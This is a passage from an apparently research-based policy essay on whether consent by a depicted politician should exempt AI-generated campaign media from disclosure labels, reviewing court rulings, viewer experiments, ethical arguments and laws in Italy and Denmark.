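States also have a serious argument that a label is an ordinary campaign disclosure. Voters already see who paid for an advertisement, and in *Smith v. Helzer* (2024) the Ninth Circuit declined to block Alaska's rules on naming donors in political ads. California asked for the same exacting scrutiny and lost, but it was defending a very large label on satirists' work. The argument would be stronger for a short notice on a party's paid advertisement, like those Wisconsin and Michigan require. It could still fail, since a political committee won an injunction against Montana's law.

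A further argument rests on consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), a privacy group that supported California, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and against using someone's likeness without permission. Mendez noted that the group had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". A statute that punished only the unauthorised use of a person's voice or face would fit the comparison better, and Minnesota's comes closest among those the courts have considered. But likeness laws commonly allow commentary and parody, and Minnesota's statute has no such exemption. The comparison also gives a state no reason to act once the person has consented, even if the video deceives every voter who sees it.

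## What labels do to viewers and to candidates

The courts that struck down these laws had little evidence about how labels affect viewers, but experiments provide more. Many viewers miss the label. Those who notice it believe a fake less, but the fake still influences them. Viewers also trust a candidate who uses a label somewhat less, even when the use of AI is harmless. No published experiment appears to vary whether the depicted politician agreed to the clip, so the evidence on media made with consent is indirect.

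Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

### Whether viewers notice the label and understand it

In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested labels drawn from Michigan and Florida law. They showed online ads for invented candidates to about 1,000 people, with one of the two labels or none. As many as 37% of participants did not recall any wording about AI afterwards, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The participants had agreed to watch the ads for a study, so people scrolling through a feed would probably miss the label more often.

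Some viewers misunderstand the labels they see. The Michigan text described the video as "manipulated by technical means" and did not mention AI. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explained that people who saw this label generally attributed the ad to techniques such as video editing, as did people who saw no label. Only wording that named AI led viewers to think of AI.

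People can remember labels well if they are paying attention. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed 204 people about 50 short clips of President Biden, each with the words "actual video" or "Deepfake" underneath. Asked later which statements were real, participants correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips. But the participants were young, averaging 22 years old. Every clip also had a label, so the study cannot show how well people would have done without one. Participants who disliked Biden did better, which is a concern for consented media because a candidate's own clips often go to people who already like the candidate.

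Memory was much worse in a more ordinary setting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and labelled the AI image for some of them. Participants had trouble recalling where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

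### How far a label weakens a false clip

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. Some posts had no label, and the others had one of several differently worded labels. Participants rated how much they believed the claim the image implied.

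Every label reduced belief, on average by 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. The wording made a difference.

| Label | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 SD |
| "False" | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 SD |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 SD |

The last row comes from the second experiment and the others from the first. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or like the post. The experiments used only misleading still images, so they can't show how a label affects an accurate message.

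A false confession on video is harder to counteract. In two experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. In a third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which noise hid the incriminating words. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

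| | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Words hidden by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | not tested |

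The warning cut reliance on the deepfake by more than a third, but about half of the people who read it still judged the person guilty because of the video. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this, because in the first experiment 52 of the 75 people who read it agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on what the official had said.

When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely flagged a real video as fake, viewers found it less credible, an effect that would help a politician who wanted to dismiss genuine footage. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it did make them less sure that the person shown was guilty, whether the video was fake or real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

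These groups were small and the people in the videos were fictional. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge. If so, it was reasonable for them to use it in their judgments. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility. But the warning was blunter than most campaign labels, and participants read it before the video began.

Many participants who recognised the deepfakes cited visual defects. In the third experiment, 30 of the 50 people who received the warning thought the video was fake, but only six of them gave the warning as a reason. As defects disappear, viewers will depend more on the label.

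In a larger experiment, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) told 1,250 people in Britain about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then saw an AI-generated witness falsely name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, with a medium-to-large effect size. People who had read the warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who never saw the video did. The politician never appeared on screen, so the accusation would have done the same damage if the woman playing the witness had approved what she was shown saying.

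A deepfake can also damage a politician's reputation even if viewers don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of a week, but that would do little to help a candidate whose opponent released the video the day before an election.

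Labels seem to have even less effect on arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The margin of error ruled out a change of more than about two points in either direction.

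The messages were accurate, concerned policies that few people feel strongly about, and were attributed to an "expert" model, so a plain AI label on a partisan message might have a larger effect. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a British sample. An AI label on an article about a major policy proposal reduced the article's perceived accuracy and readers' interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it.

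A label shows viewers only whether the recorded event happened. This matters a great deal for a fabricated confession, whose force comes from the event, but less for a candidate's argument about taxes, which is as good or bad in a cloned voice as in a real one. A label may therefore have little effect on the persuasiveness of a policy message made with the candidate's consent, although this comparison moves from text to video and nobody has tested it directly.

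### Why unlabelled fakes may gain credibility

If only some synthetic posts carry labels, viewers may assume that an unlabelled post is real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the older implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false stories make the ones without warnings more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

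*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested labels on Instagram-style posts in Germany. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labelled posts also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

By a rough calculation, this effect would outweigh the benefit of labels if fewer than one fake in six carried one. If 30 of every 100 fakes are labelled, the labelled ones lose 8.1 units of credibility in total (30 × 0.27) and the unlabelled ones gain 3.8 (70 × 0.054), so labelling still does more good than harm. The true threshold is probably lower than one in six, because viewers who rarely see labels have less reason to expect them.

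The labelled share is probably above one in six, but not by much, since the Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI-made ads and Indicator's audit of platforms both put it at no more than about 30%. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran AI detectors on websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. The amount of AI-generated text and images rose significantly, and here too campaigns often did not disclose that they had used AI.

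State laws made little difference to how much AI content campaigns produced. Candidates in states with deepfake laws used modestly less of it in federal races, but not in state or municipal ones. Most of those laws cover only deceptive media, so a lot of the undisclosed content was probably legal. The study covers text and images, but not the video and audio that most deepfake disputes are about. Detectors also make mistakes.

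*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. A label on an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post and willingness to share it, even when the claim was accurate. When only some posts had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports similar effects from focus groups and a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants also became more likely to believe unlabelled false claims and to doubt labelled true ones, according to a summary published by CISPA, a German research centre.

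This is a problem for rules that exempt consented media. In Minnesota or Indiana, an approved clone can appear without a notice beside labelled attack ads, and viewers who have learned that synthetic ads carry labels will have more reason to take the clone for a real recording. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured a small effect in favour of unlabelled clips.

### What the label costs the candidate

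In the New York University experiment, labels also lowered viewers' ratings of the candidate who used AI, for "both deceptive and more harmless uses", according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which quotes a *Washington Post* report on the study. Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because so many viewers had missed the label.

The penalty came from viewers rating candidates who belonged to their own party or had no stated party. Viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could hardly lower those scores further. Brennen pointed out that this pattern could matter more than the averages suggest, because political ads are better at raising money and getting supporters to the polls than at changing votes.

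Viewers of unlabeled attack ads rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, the attacker's rating fell significantly and the target's did not change, which Brennen had not expected. A label on unconsented media may therefore damage the publisher's reputation without repairing that of the person depicted.

The experiment closest to testing consented media comes from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members make campaign ads. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes two versions of an ad in which a mock mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with an opponent. Both had the same script, but in one AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or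 generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

Approval "declined sharply" as soon as the label appeared. Viewers became more sceptical of the message even when the version they watched was made without AI, so the label alone was enough to cause the drop. A larger label measurably reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice a smaller one. People less familiar with technology were more likely to lose trust.

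The AAPC has an interest in this result, since its members must comply with label laws. Campaigns & Elections reports no sample size or effect size, so the study is better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large it is. The study is still useful because its design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the AI, and the penalty agrees with what Brennen found.

The findings on size create a difficulty for legislators, because a label prominent enough to inform viewers also reduces their trust in the candidate. A campaign that must include a label therefore has a reason to make it as small as the law allows. Size rules like Colorado's prevent this, but the courts in California and Hawaii objected to such rules as too burdensome.

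### The missing test of approval

Brennen's team separated promotional ads from attack ads, and the AAPC Foundation showed a candidate in his own ad. Neither told some viewers that the depicted person had approved the AI version and others that he had not. A direct test would show everyone the same labelled clip and vary only what they are told about the person's approval.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) surveyed more than 7,600 Americans and divided campaign uses of AI into operations, voter outreach and deception. Respondents disliked AI in campaigns generally and objected most to deception. The survey leaves a similar gap, because its categories do not distinguish a campaign's use of AI on its own candidate from its use on an opponent. One respondent might class a clone that the candidate approved as outreach, while another might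 class it as deception.

In March 2026 the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) asked 213 of its members about an ad with a realistic AI recording of a candidate reading a quotation that the candidate had given to a newspaper but never said on tape. According to AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 48% considered this ethical if the ad disclosed it, and 14% if it did not. The quotation was real in both cases, so disclosure made the difference. The AAPC did not specify whether the candidate had agreed to the recording. The survey's margin of error is 6.7 points, far smaller than the 34-point gap.

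One Republican respondent wanted disclosure when AI produces "a likeness of another person". That rule would exempt a candidate's own clone, much as YouTube exempts cloning one's own voice. Voters may not agree with it. In the New York University study, people in both parties preferred labels on any use of AI, even innocuous uses. They gave the least support to requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the approach most states had taken.

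Invented candidates are convenient for experiments because nobody has an opinion of them, but a voter who has known a senator for 20 years may react differently to a label on the senator's cloned voice. Data on real campaigns would help, but Babwah Brennen, de la Puerta and Sanderson (2025) argue in *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* that researchers need much more transparency about AI-generated political ads before they can measure the effects.

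### What this means for a label on consented media

A candidate who labels an approved clone should expect a small loss of trust, mostly among supporters and people unfamiliar with AI. The loss probably does not depend on whether the message is true, since labels reduced belief in accurate posts too. In the sample clip of a candidate speaking Spanish, a label would correct the impression that the candidate speaks the language, but it might also make some viewers doubt policies the candidate really holds.

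Labels may do more harm to candidates who rely on videos to excite their followers. Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California in 2026, shared AI videos, many made by fans, of himself and his opponents. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) speculates that such clips are meant to spread among people who already like the candidate and bring in donations. If so, the clips' audience is the group whose ratings fell in the New York University study.

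A label might do less harm if it explains why the campaign used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher explained that it protected someone's privacy than when it cited cost or gave a simple disclaimer. The generated images still lowered trust compared with photographs. By analogy, a notice that the speaker lost her voice to illness, as Jennifer Wexton did, might do better than a bare "AI-generated". A notice that the candidate approved the video might also help, but that is a guess. Any explanation would have to be short enough for people to read.

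The legally required wording may matter more than anything the campaign adds. For candidates who portray themselves, California's AB 502 prescribes "This video has been manipulated". In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced belief almost twice as much as "AI-Generated". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews earlier research which found that people take the word to mean someone intended to mislead them. California therefore attaches an accusatory word to the one kind of deepfake whose subject has agreed to it. The state's alternative wording names AI and is less accusatory, so a campaign committee that can use it has good reason to do so. Wisconsin's notices also name AI and are also less accusatory.

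## Whether consent should change the duty to disclose

A deepfake can wrong the person it depicts by misusing their face or voice, and it can wrong the audience by misleading them. A politician who consents has no complaint about misuse. Minnesota's law exempts deepfakes made with the subject's consent even if they mislead viewers, while Colorado's does not. Which approach is better depends on how much viewers can still be harmed when the politician has consented.

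### Misusing a person and misleading an audience

Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019), in *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, worked through eight hypothetical scenarios about the 2020 US presidential election and distinguished harm to the voters who watch a deepfake, harm to the candidates it depicts, and threats to the integrity of the election. The election law scholar Rebecca Green (2019), in *Counterfeit Campaign Speech*, drew nearly the same distinctions for fabricated material that appears to come from a candidate.

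*How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (Diakopoulos and Johnson, Nieman Lab, 2019) describes a hypothetical video released by a veterans' group that supports Seth Moulton, a Democratic presidential candidate. The video includes an unlabeled synthetic scene of him saving soldiers in Iraq. Some viewers take the scene for a reporter's footage, and soldiers from Moulton's platoon complain that it exaggerates what happened. Diakopoulos and Johnson raise the missing disclosure and the missing consent as separate problems. If Moulton had approved the scene, he would have had no grievance, but viewers would have been just as wrong about what they were watching.

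In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter explains how a deepfake wrongs the person it depicts. She combines Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means with Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that we are our bodies rather than owners of them. Other people know us by our face and voice, so someone who copies these realistically takes over part of our identity. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation", which forbids others to portray them realistically in ways they would object to. A fabricated sexual video therefore wrongs its subject even if nobody else ever sees it.

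Consent removes the wrong of portraying people in ways they would object to, but de Ruiter doesn't think it makes a deepfake acceptable by itself. The maker should also have no malicious intent and should announce that the material is a deepfake, unless this is already obvious. A politician's signed consent meets only one of these three conditions.

A candidate who consents to a fabricated speech helps to make it and so also shares responsibility if it fools viewers, whereas a candidate whose opponent fabricates the speech is a victim. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (2024) accordingly treats the honesty of everyone involved as a separate subject.

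According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, New York addresses the two wrongs in separate statutes. Its election law covers deception, while another act makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's likeness or voice in advertising without written consent.

### The case for exempting consented media

Supporters of an exemption argue that an approved message belongs to the candidate, who will answer for it. Politicians already read speeches that other people wrote, and nobody expects a notice. Green's account of harm to voters helps this argument, because the worst outcome it describes is that someone votes for a candidate because of views the candidate doesn't hold. A voter who hears an approved script at least learns what the candidate is willing to endorse. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) takes this view. Its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, a professional standard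 for members, requires no label when a voice clone reads a radio ad script that the candidate approved.

This argument justifies the words better than the recording, since approving a script doesn't mean the candidate gave the speech shown. Candidates can also be held responsible for a message only if the public knows they approved it. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who secretly orders an audio clip of himself making inflammatory statements about a minority. Because the clip is recognisably a deepfake, he can benefit from its effect on voters and deny responsibility. Nobody is held responsible for the message, even though he consented to the clip and the audience knows it is fake. Candidates who want credit for adopting a message should have to do so publicly.

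The exemption is more appealing for translation. Few people feel cheated by a dubbed film, and a candidate who addresses voters in their own language does them a service. De Ruiter thinks a malaria campaign in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages needed no warning, because other people supplied the voices and viewers could hear that Beckham wasn't really speaking. A cloned voice removes that clue. AAPC's example of a translation that needs no label is a printed mailer, which doesn't suggest that the candidate speaks Spanish. If viewers come to expect cloned dubbing as they now expect dubbed films, legislators could drop the label.

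A label could also stigmatise people who speak through a cloned voice because of illness or disability. Nobody requires a notice for a hearing aid or a sign-language interpreter. A politician in Jennifer Wexton's position might have to label every clip, and labels somewhat reduce trust in candidates even when the use of AI is harmless. De Ruiter counts restored voices among the technology's benefits because they give people more control over how they present themselves.

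Opponents can answer that voters have a legitimate interest in a candidate's health. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose article helped found American privacy law, wrote that a speech impediment was a private matter in an ordinary person but a fair subject of comment in a would-be congressman. Green cites the passage to argue that candidates still deserve protection from people who fabricate an impediment, whereas a restored voice hides a real one. But Warren and Brandeis were defending other people's freedom to discuss the candidate. They did not claim that candidates must announce an impediment every time they speak, so the passage gives only weak support for a permanent label.

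The remaining argument is that forced labels burden political speech, and the courts' preference for counter-speech supports it. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) praises the Hawaii ruling on this ground and lists the remedies the judge thought workable, including crowd-sourced fact-checking and a public database of deceptive material. But counter-speech works less well against consented media, because the depicted politician has an incentive to keep quiet and leave an opponent or journalist to prove that the clip is synthetic.

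Green compares a label on faked speech with the notice of who paid for an ad. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court divided 5–4 over corporate campaign spending but upheld disclosure rules by 8–1, reasoning that disclosure helps people "evaluate the arguments to which they are being subjected". The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a sponsor's name identifies who is speaking, while an AI label can make viewers doubt the message itself. The Court had held in *McIntyre* (1995) that Ohio could not ban anonymous leaflets simply to give voters more information. Supporters of a label on media made with the subject's consent therefore need to identify a false belief the label would correct.

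### The case for the same duty whoever agreed

That false belief is usually about the candidate personally. A clone can make someone appear fluent in a language, recovered from a stroke, or present in a flooded town they never visited. Eric Adams's consent to his calls did not correct the impression that he spoke Mandarin. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Jean-Luc Mélenchon used an optical illusion to appear in seven places at once. Green cites it while warning that realistic holograms could lead people to distrust even what they witness in person. Such an appearance is a stunt if it is announced beforehand, but without an announcement it would be a false claim that the candidate was there.

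The simplest reply is that campaigns have always flattered their candidates by choosing the lighting, cutting the coughs and exaggerating war records. Diakopoulos and Johnson accept that exaggeration is old, but think deepfakes expand the possibilities for it. A viewer who hears an exaggerated story can doubt the storyteller, whereas footage of the event looks like independent proof. A campaign caught faking such footage may suffer for it. Green cites research by Michael Cobb and colleagues (2013) suggesting that voters punish politicians when flattering information about them turns out to be false. But that threat restrains only campaigns that expect to be caught.

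A more serious objection is that deepfakes seem to have changed few elections, if any. In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2025) contrasts the well-documented harm to individuals, chiefly women whose faces appear in fabricated pornography, with the almost complete lack of measurable effect on elections. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign released fabricated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official many Republicans disliked. About half a year later, DeSantis left the race and endorsed Trump. Cavedon-Taylor thinks deepfakes have so little effect because politics already contains so much spin and lying that they can hardly make it worse. If so, the law should concentrate on protecting the people depicted, and a person who consents needs no protection.

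This is a good argument against heavy penalties but a weaker one against labels. The DeSantis images were an attack, which the target could denounce. An election result can't show how many voters held a false belief about a candidate's health. The law also requires sponsor notices without proof that an unnamed sponsor ever swung an election. Cavedon-Taylor thinks deepfakes could do much more damage if politics became more truthful, so the lack of harm so far is not very reassuring.

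Unlabelled authorised clones could make genuine recordings easier to deny. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on tape can dismiss the tape as fake, an advantage the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Suppose a campaign regularly publishes unlabelled clones of its candidate, and then a real recording emerges in which the candidate insults voters. The campaign can point to its own videos as proof that anyone could have made the recording. If it had labelled every clone, it would at least find it harder to pass off the recording as one of its own leaked drafts.

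A candidate could still dismiss real footage as an opponent's deepfake, however, so hostile deepfakes alone provide much of the liar's dividend. Labels may even add to it, since De Ruiter notes that declared deepfakes remind viewers that other footage could be an undeclared fake. Nobody seems to have measured how much consented media adds to the problem, so the liar's dividend is at best a supporting reason for labeling that media.

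Viewers also have no practical way to check consent. If approved clones were exempt from labeling, a realistic clip with no label could be a genuine recording, an approved clone or an illegal fake. Requiring labels on approved clones too would at least let viewers rule them out. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* describes two recent cases. The Trump administration allowed an ad for the mortgage company Fannie Mae to use an AI clone of the president's voice. The National Republican Senatorial Committee cloned the voice and image of the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer without permission. It put the words "AI GENERATED" in a corner of the video, but the label did not indicate whether Schumer had agreed.

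Supporters of an exemption can reply that the source of a clip often makes consent clear. Voters can reasonably assume that a candidate approved a video on the candidate's own channel, and a regulator can ask for the signed release. This holds for most paid advertising, but viewers lose that context when one of the candidate's supporters downloads and forwards the clip.

Exempting media made with the subject's consent would also favour whoever controls the likeness. Candidates seldom approve hostile clones, so the duty to label would fall mainly on their critics. People can fairly claim more freedom with their own faces than strangers have. De Ruiter's right to digital self-representation partly supports this claim, because it lets people stop others from fabricating their speech. But a right to control one's likeness doesn't include a right to mislead viewers.

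Critics of a candidate may already face more pressure to be open about using AI than people who flatter one. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including Indian consultants and influencers who make AI content. They sorted depictions of candidates by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the content promoted or attacked the candidate. Creators made the AI obvious or the content promotional to limit reputational and legal risk. A hidden clone that flatters a candidate escapes much of that pressure, and exempting it from disclosure because the candidate consented would remove a legal check as well.

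Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports an analysis of an incident database in which many deepfakes were meant to improve a politician's reputation. Most entries weren't meant to mislead anyone, which is a good reason to limit any duty to disclose to clips that viewers could mistake for real.

### Three compromises

A lighter label for consented media could mean smaller type or milder wording. Smaller type is a poor choice because many viewers already miss labels, but milder wording is more promising. AAPC recommends specific terms such as "Translated", "Synthetic voice", "Simulated" and "Re-enactment", because a generic AI label doesn't tell voters which part is real. Consultants have an interest in mild wording, but they are right that specific terms are better. "Translated" corrects the mistake a viewer is likely to make without implying wrongdoing,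 as "manipulated" does. These terms describe how the clip was made, so legislators could require them of every publisher without having to decide who had consented.

Another compromise would require a label only when a clip misstates a fact that matters to voters. Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* comes close to this. It never mentions consent and, like Montana's law, covers realistic fakes made to injure a reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". It prohibits these fakes unless they carry a standard label.

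AAPC's test goes further. Consultants must consider whether the content implies a factual claim, whether they have independent evidence for that claim, and whether the content substitutes for that evidence. If it does, they should not distribute it, even with a label.

Both rules aim at deception and leave harmless uses alone. Their weakness is that the campaign has to decide whether its own clip is covered. A consultant may sincerely think that a candidate's fluency in Spanish doesn't matter, and many Spanish-speaking voters may disagree. A California court has found one test based on electoral harm too vague. A duty to label every realistic clip covers more harmless material, but a campaign can follow it without guessing what voters care about.

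A label could also state who approved the clip, as in "Synthetic voice, approved by the candidate". It would give viewers information about consent that they otherwise lack, and stop de Ruiter's extremist from disowning his clip. A hostile faker could copy the words, but the candidate could then expose the lie. The notice must mention the synthetic voice as well as the approval, because "Authorised by" alone looks like the sponsor's line on any other ad, and voters would learn nothing from it about how the campaign made the clip.

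### Translation, a restored voice, an invented rally and a dead leader

Four cases show where these positions differ:

- A candidate's real English speech appears in Spanish, in a cloned voice with matching lip movements.
- A candidate who can no longer speak delivers a new speech in a clone of their old voice.
- A campaign generates a video of its candidate addressing a packed stadium. The candidate approved the video, but the rally never took place.
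- A party publishes a dead leader's endorsement of a current candidate. The leader's children agreed, but the leader left no instructions.

| | Consent exempts | Same label for all | AAPC's test | Label if a material fact is false | "Approved by" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation** | No label | Label | Label optional | Label if fluency matters to voters | "Translated by AI, approved by the candidate" |
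| **Restored voice** | No label | Label | No label | Label if voters don't know of the condition and it matters to them | "Synthetic voice, approved by the candidate" |
| **Invented rally** | No label | Label | Do not publish | Label | Not enough unless it also states that the rally is simulated |
| **Dead leader** | Depends on whether heirs can consent | Label | Do not publish without evidence of the leader's view | Label if viewers could believe in the endorsement | "Written by the party, approved by the family" |

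The positions differ on translation, but the practical difference is small. Green would leave misleading edits of real speeches out of a ban because journalists can air the full recording. Similarly, anyone can compare a translated speech with the English original. The comparison shows what the candidate argued, but not whether the candidate speaks Spanish. The label "Translated" would clear that up, so even a legally exempt campaign would lose little by adding it. A new script with no English recording is harder to check, and the case for exempting it is weaker.

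The positions differ more sharply when a politician speaks through a synthetic restoration of their own voice. The politician is present and chose the words. A uniform rule would require a notice on every clip for the rest of the politician's career, while a complete exemption would let a candidate hide a serious illness.

On De Ruiter's account, an act deceives only if someone comes to accept something false, and people who know about the illness do not mistake a restored voice for the natural one. So a politician who has announced the condition publicly, and keeps a notice on their own pages, could reasonably leave individual clips unlabelled. Some strangers would still misunderstand, but that seems acceptable if it lets a disabled person speak without a permanent warning. A candidate who conceals the condition should not get the same allowance.

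The invented rally is the strongest case against a consent exemption. The candidate may mean every word, but the video misrepresents the event and the size of the crowd. De Ruiter reports that faking popular support in this way is called "crowd-turfing". Adding "approved by the candidate" would make the deception worse, because the candidate would then be vouching for a rally that never happened.

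A notice such as "Simulated rally" lets viewers know that the footage is simulated. AAPC's refusal to allow the video on any terms is defensible as a professional standard, since some people still rely on a fake after reading a warning. The same ban would be harder to justify as a law, because it would stop a campaign from showing an imagined scene that it had openly described as imagined.

The dead leader's endorsement raises the question of who can consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) groups resurrection with translation as "fabrication with consent". The phrase fits translation better, because permission for a resurrection comes from the heirs, not the leader. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who usually know the person's wishes best, but would treat the person's own explicit refusal differently. Robin Williams, for example, barred commercial use of his voice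 and image for 25 years after his death.

The heirs' consent works well enough for the artificial Salvador Dalí that greets visitors to a museum in Florida, which the Dalí Foundation authorised and which makes no claims about present events. A political endorsement, however, gives the dead person a new opinion, and the heirs may gain from it, as M. K. Stalin did from his father's AI-generated speech. Many viewers will know that the leader has died, so they learn little from the label "AI-generated". They need to know that the party wrote the endorsement and that the family, rather than the leader, approved it.

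## Ways of writing consent into the law

Legislatures write the subject's consent into the law in different ways. Italy makes the lack of consent part of a crime, while France accepts either consent or a label. India requires a label regardless of consent. California has a special rule for candidates who portray themselves, and Brazil bans deepfakes from campaigns even when the person shown has authorised them. Several of these rules work differently in practice than their wording suggests.

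### Lack of consent as part of the offence

Italy created its deepfake offence in Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which Apa and Marchisotti (2025), in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*, describe as a law to ease the application of the AI Act. Vaccari (2025), in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell’intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, quotes the new Article 612-quater of the penal code, which sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes "unjust harm" to a person by publishing or passing on, without that person's consent, images, video or voices that AI has falsified or altered. The material must also be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine.

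The offence covers a hostile fake like clip B, in which the opponent appears to promise to close a veterans' clinic, if the opponent can show harm. It does not cover a clone the subject approved, however misleading. Unlike Minnesota's offence, it also does not cover a volunteer's flattering deepfake, because that harms nobody. The article has no safe harbour for labels, but a clip with a prominent label might not be capable of deceiving anyone.

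The wording is odd in a way that may help politicians, because the consent that matters is that of the person harmed, who need not be the person shown. Suppose an AI-generated witness falsely accuses a candidate, and the real woman whose face appears has agreed to it. On a literal reading, the offence could still apply because the candidate is the victim and never consented.

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act without one if the victim is a public authority targeted because of their official functions. A fake of a minister doing ministerial work might therefore lead to a prosecution without a complaint, while a challenger with no office would have to file one. Criminal cases are also slower than campaigns. In October 2026 Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, was turning to a trademark to protect her identity, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets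 AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026).

Law 132 also raised the penalty for an older crime against voters. Anyone who uses AI to deceive people, either to stop them from exercising a political right or to make them exercise it against their will, now faces two to six years in prison. An approved clone could in principle fall under this provision, because the depicted person's consent is no defence to deceiving someone else. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the deception changed what a voter did, which is rarely possible with a secret ballot.

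Denmark has proposed a civil right against digital imitation. The government notified the EU of a *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* that would bar anyone from making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The right would cover faces, voices and movements and last for 50 years after death. A publisher could be liable without intending harm, and the person imitated could claim compensation, but the state could not prosecute.

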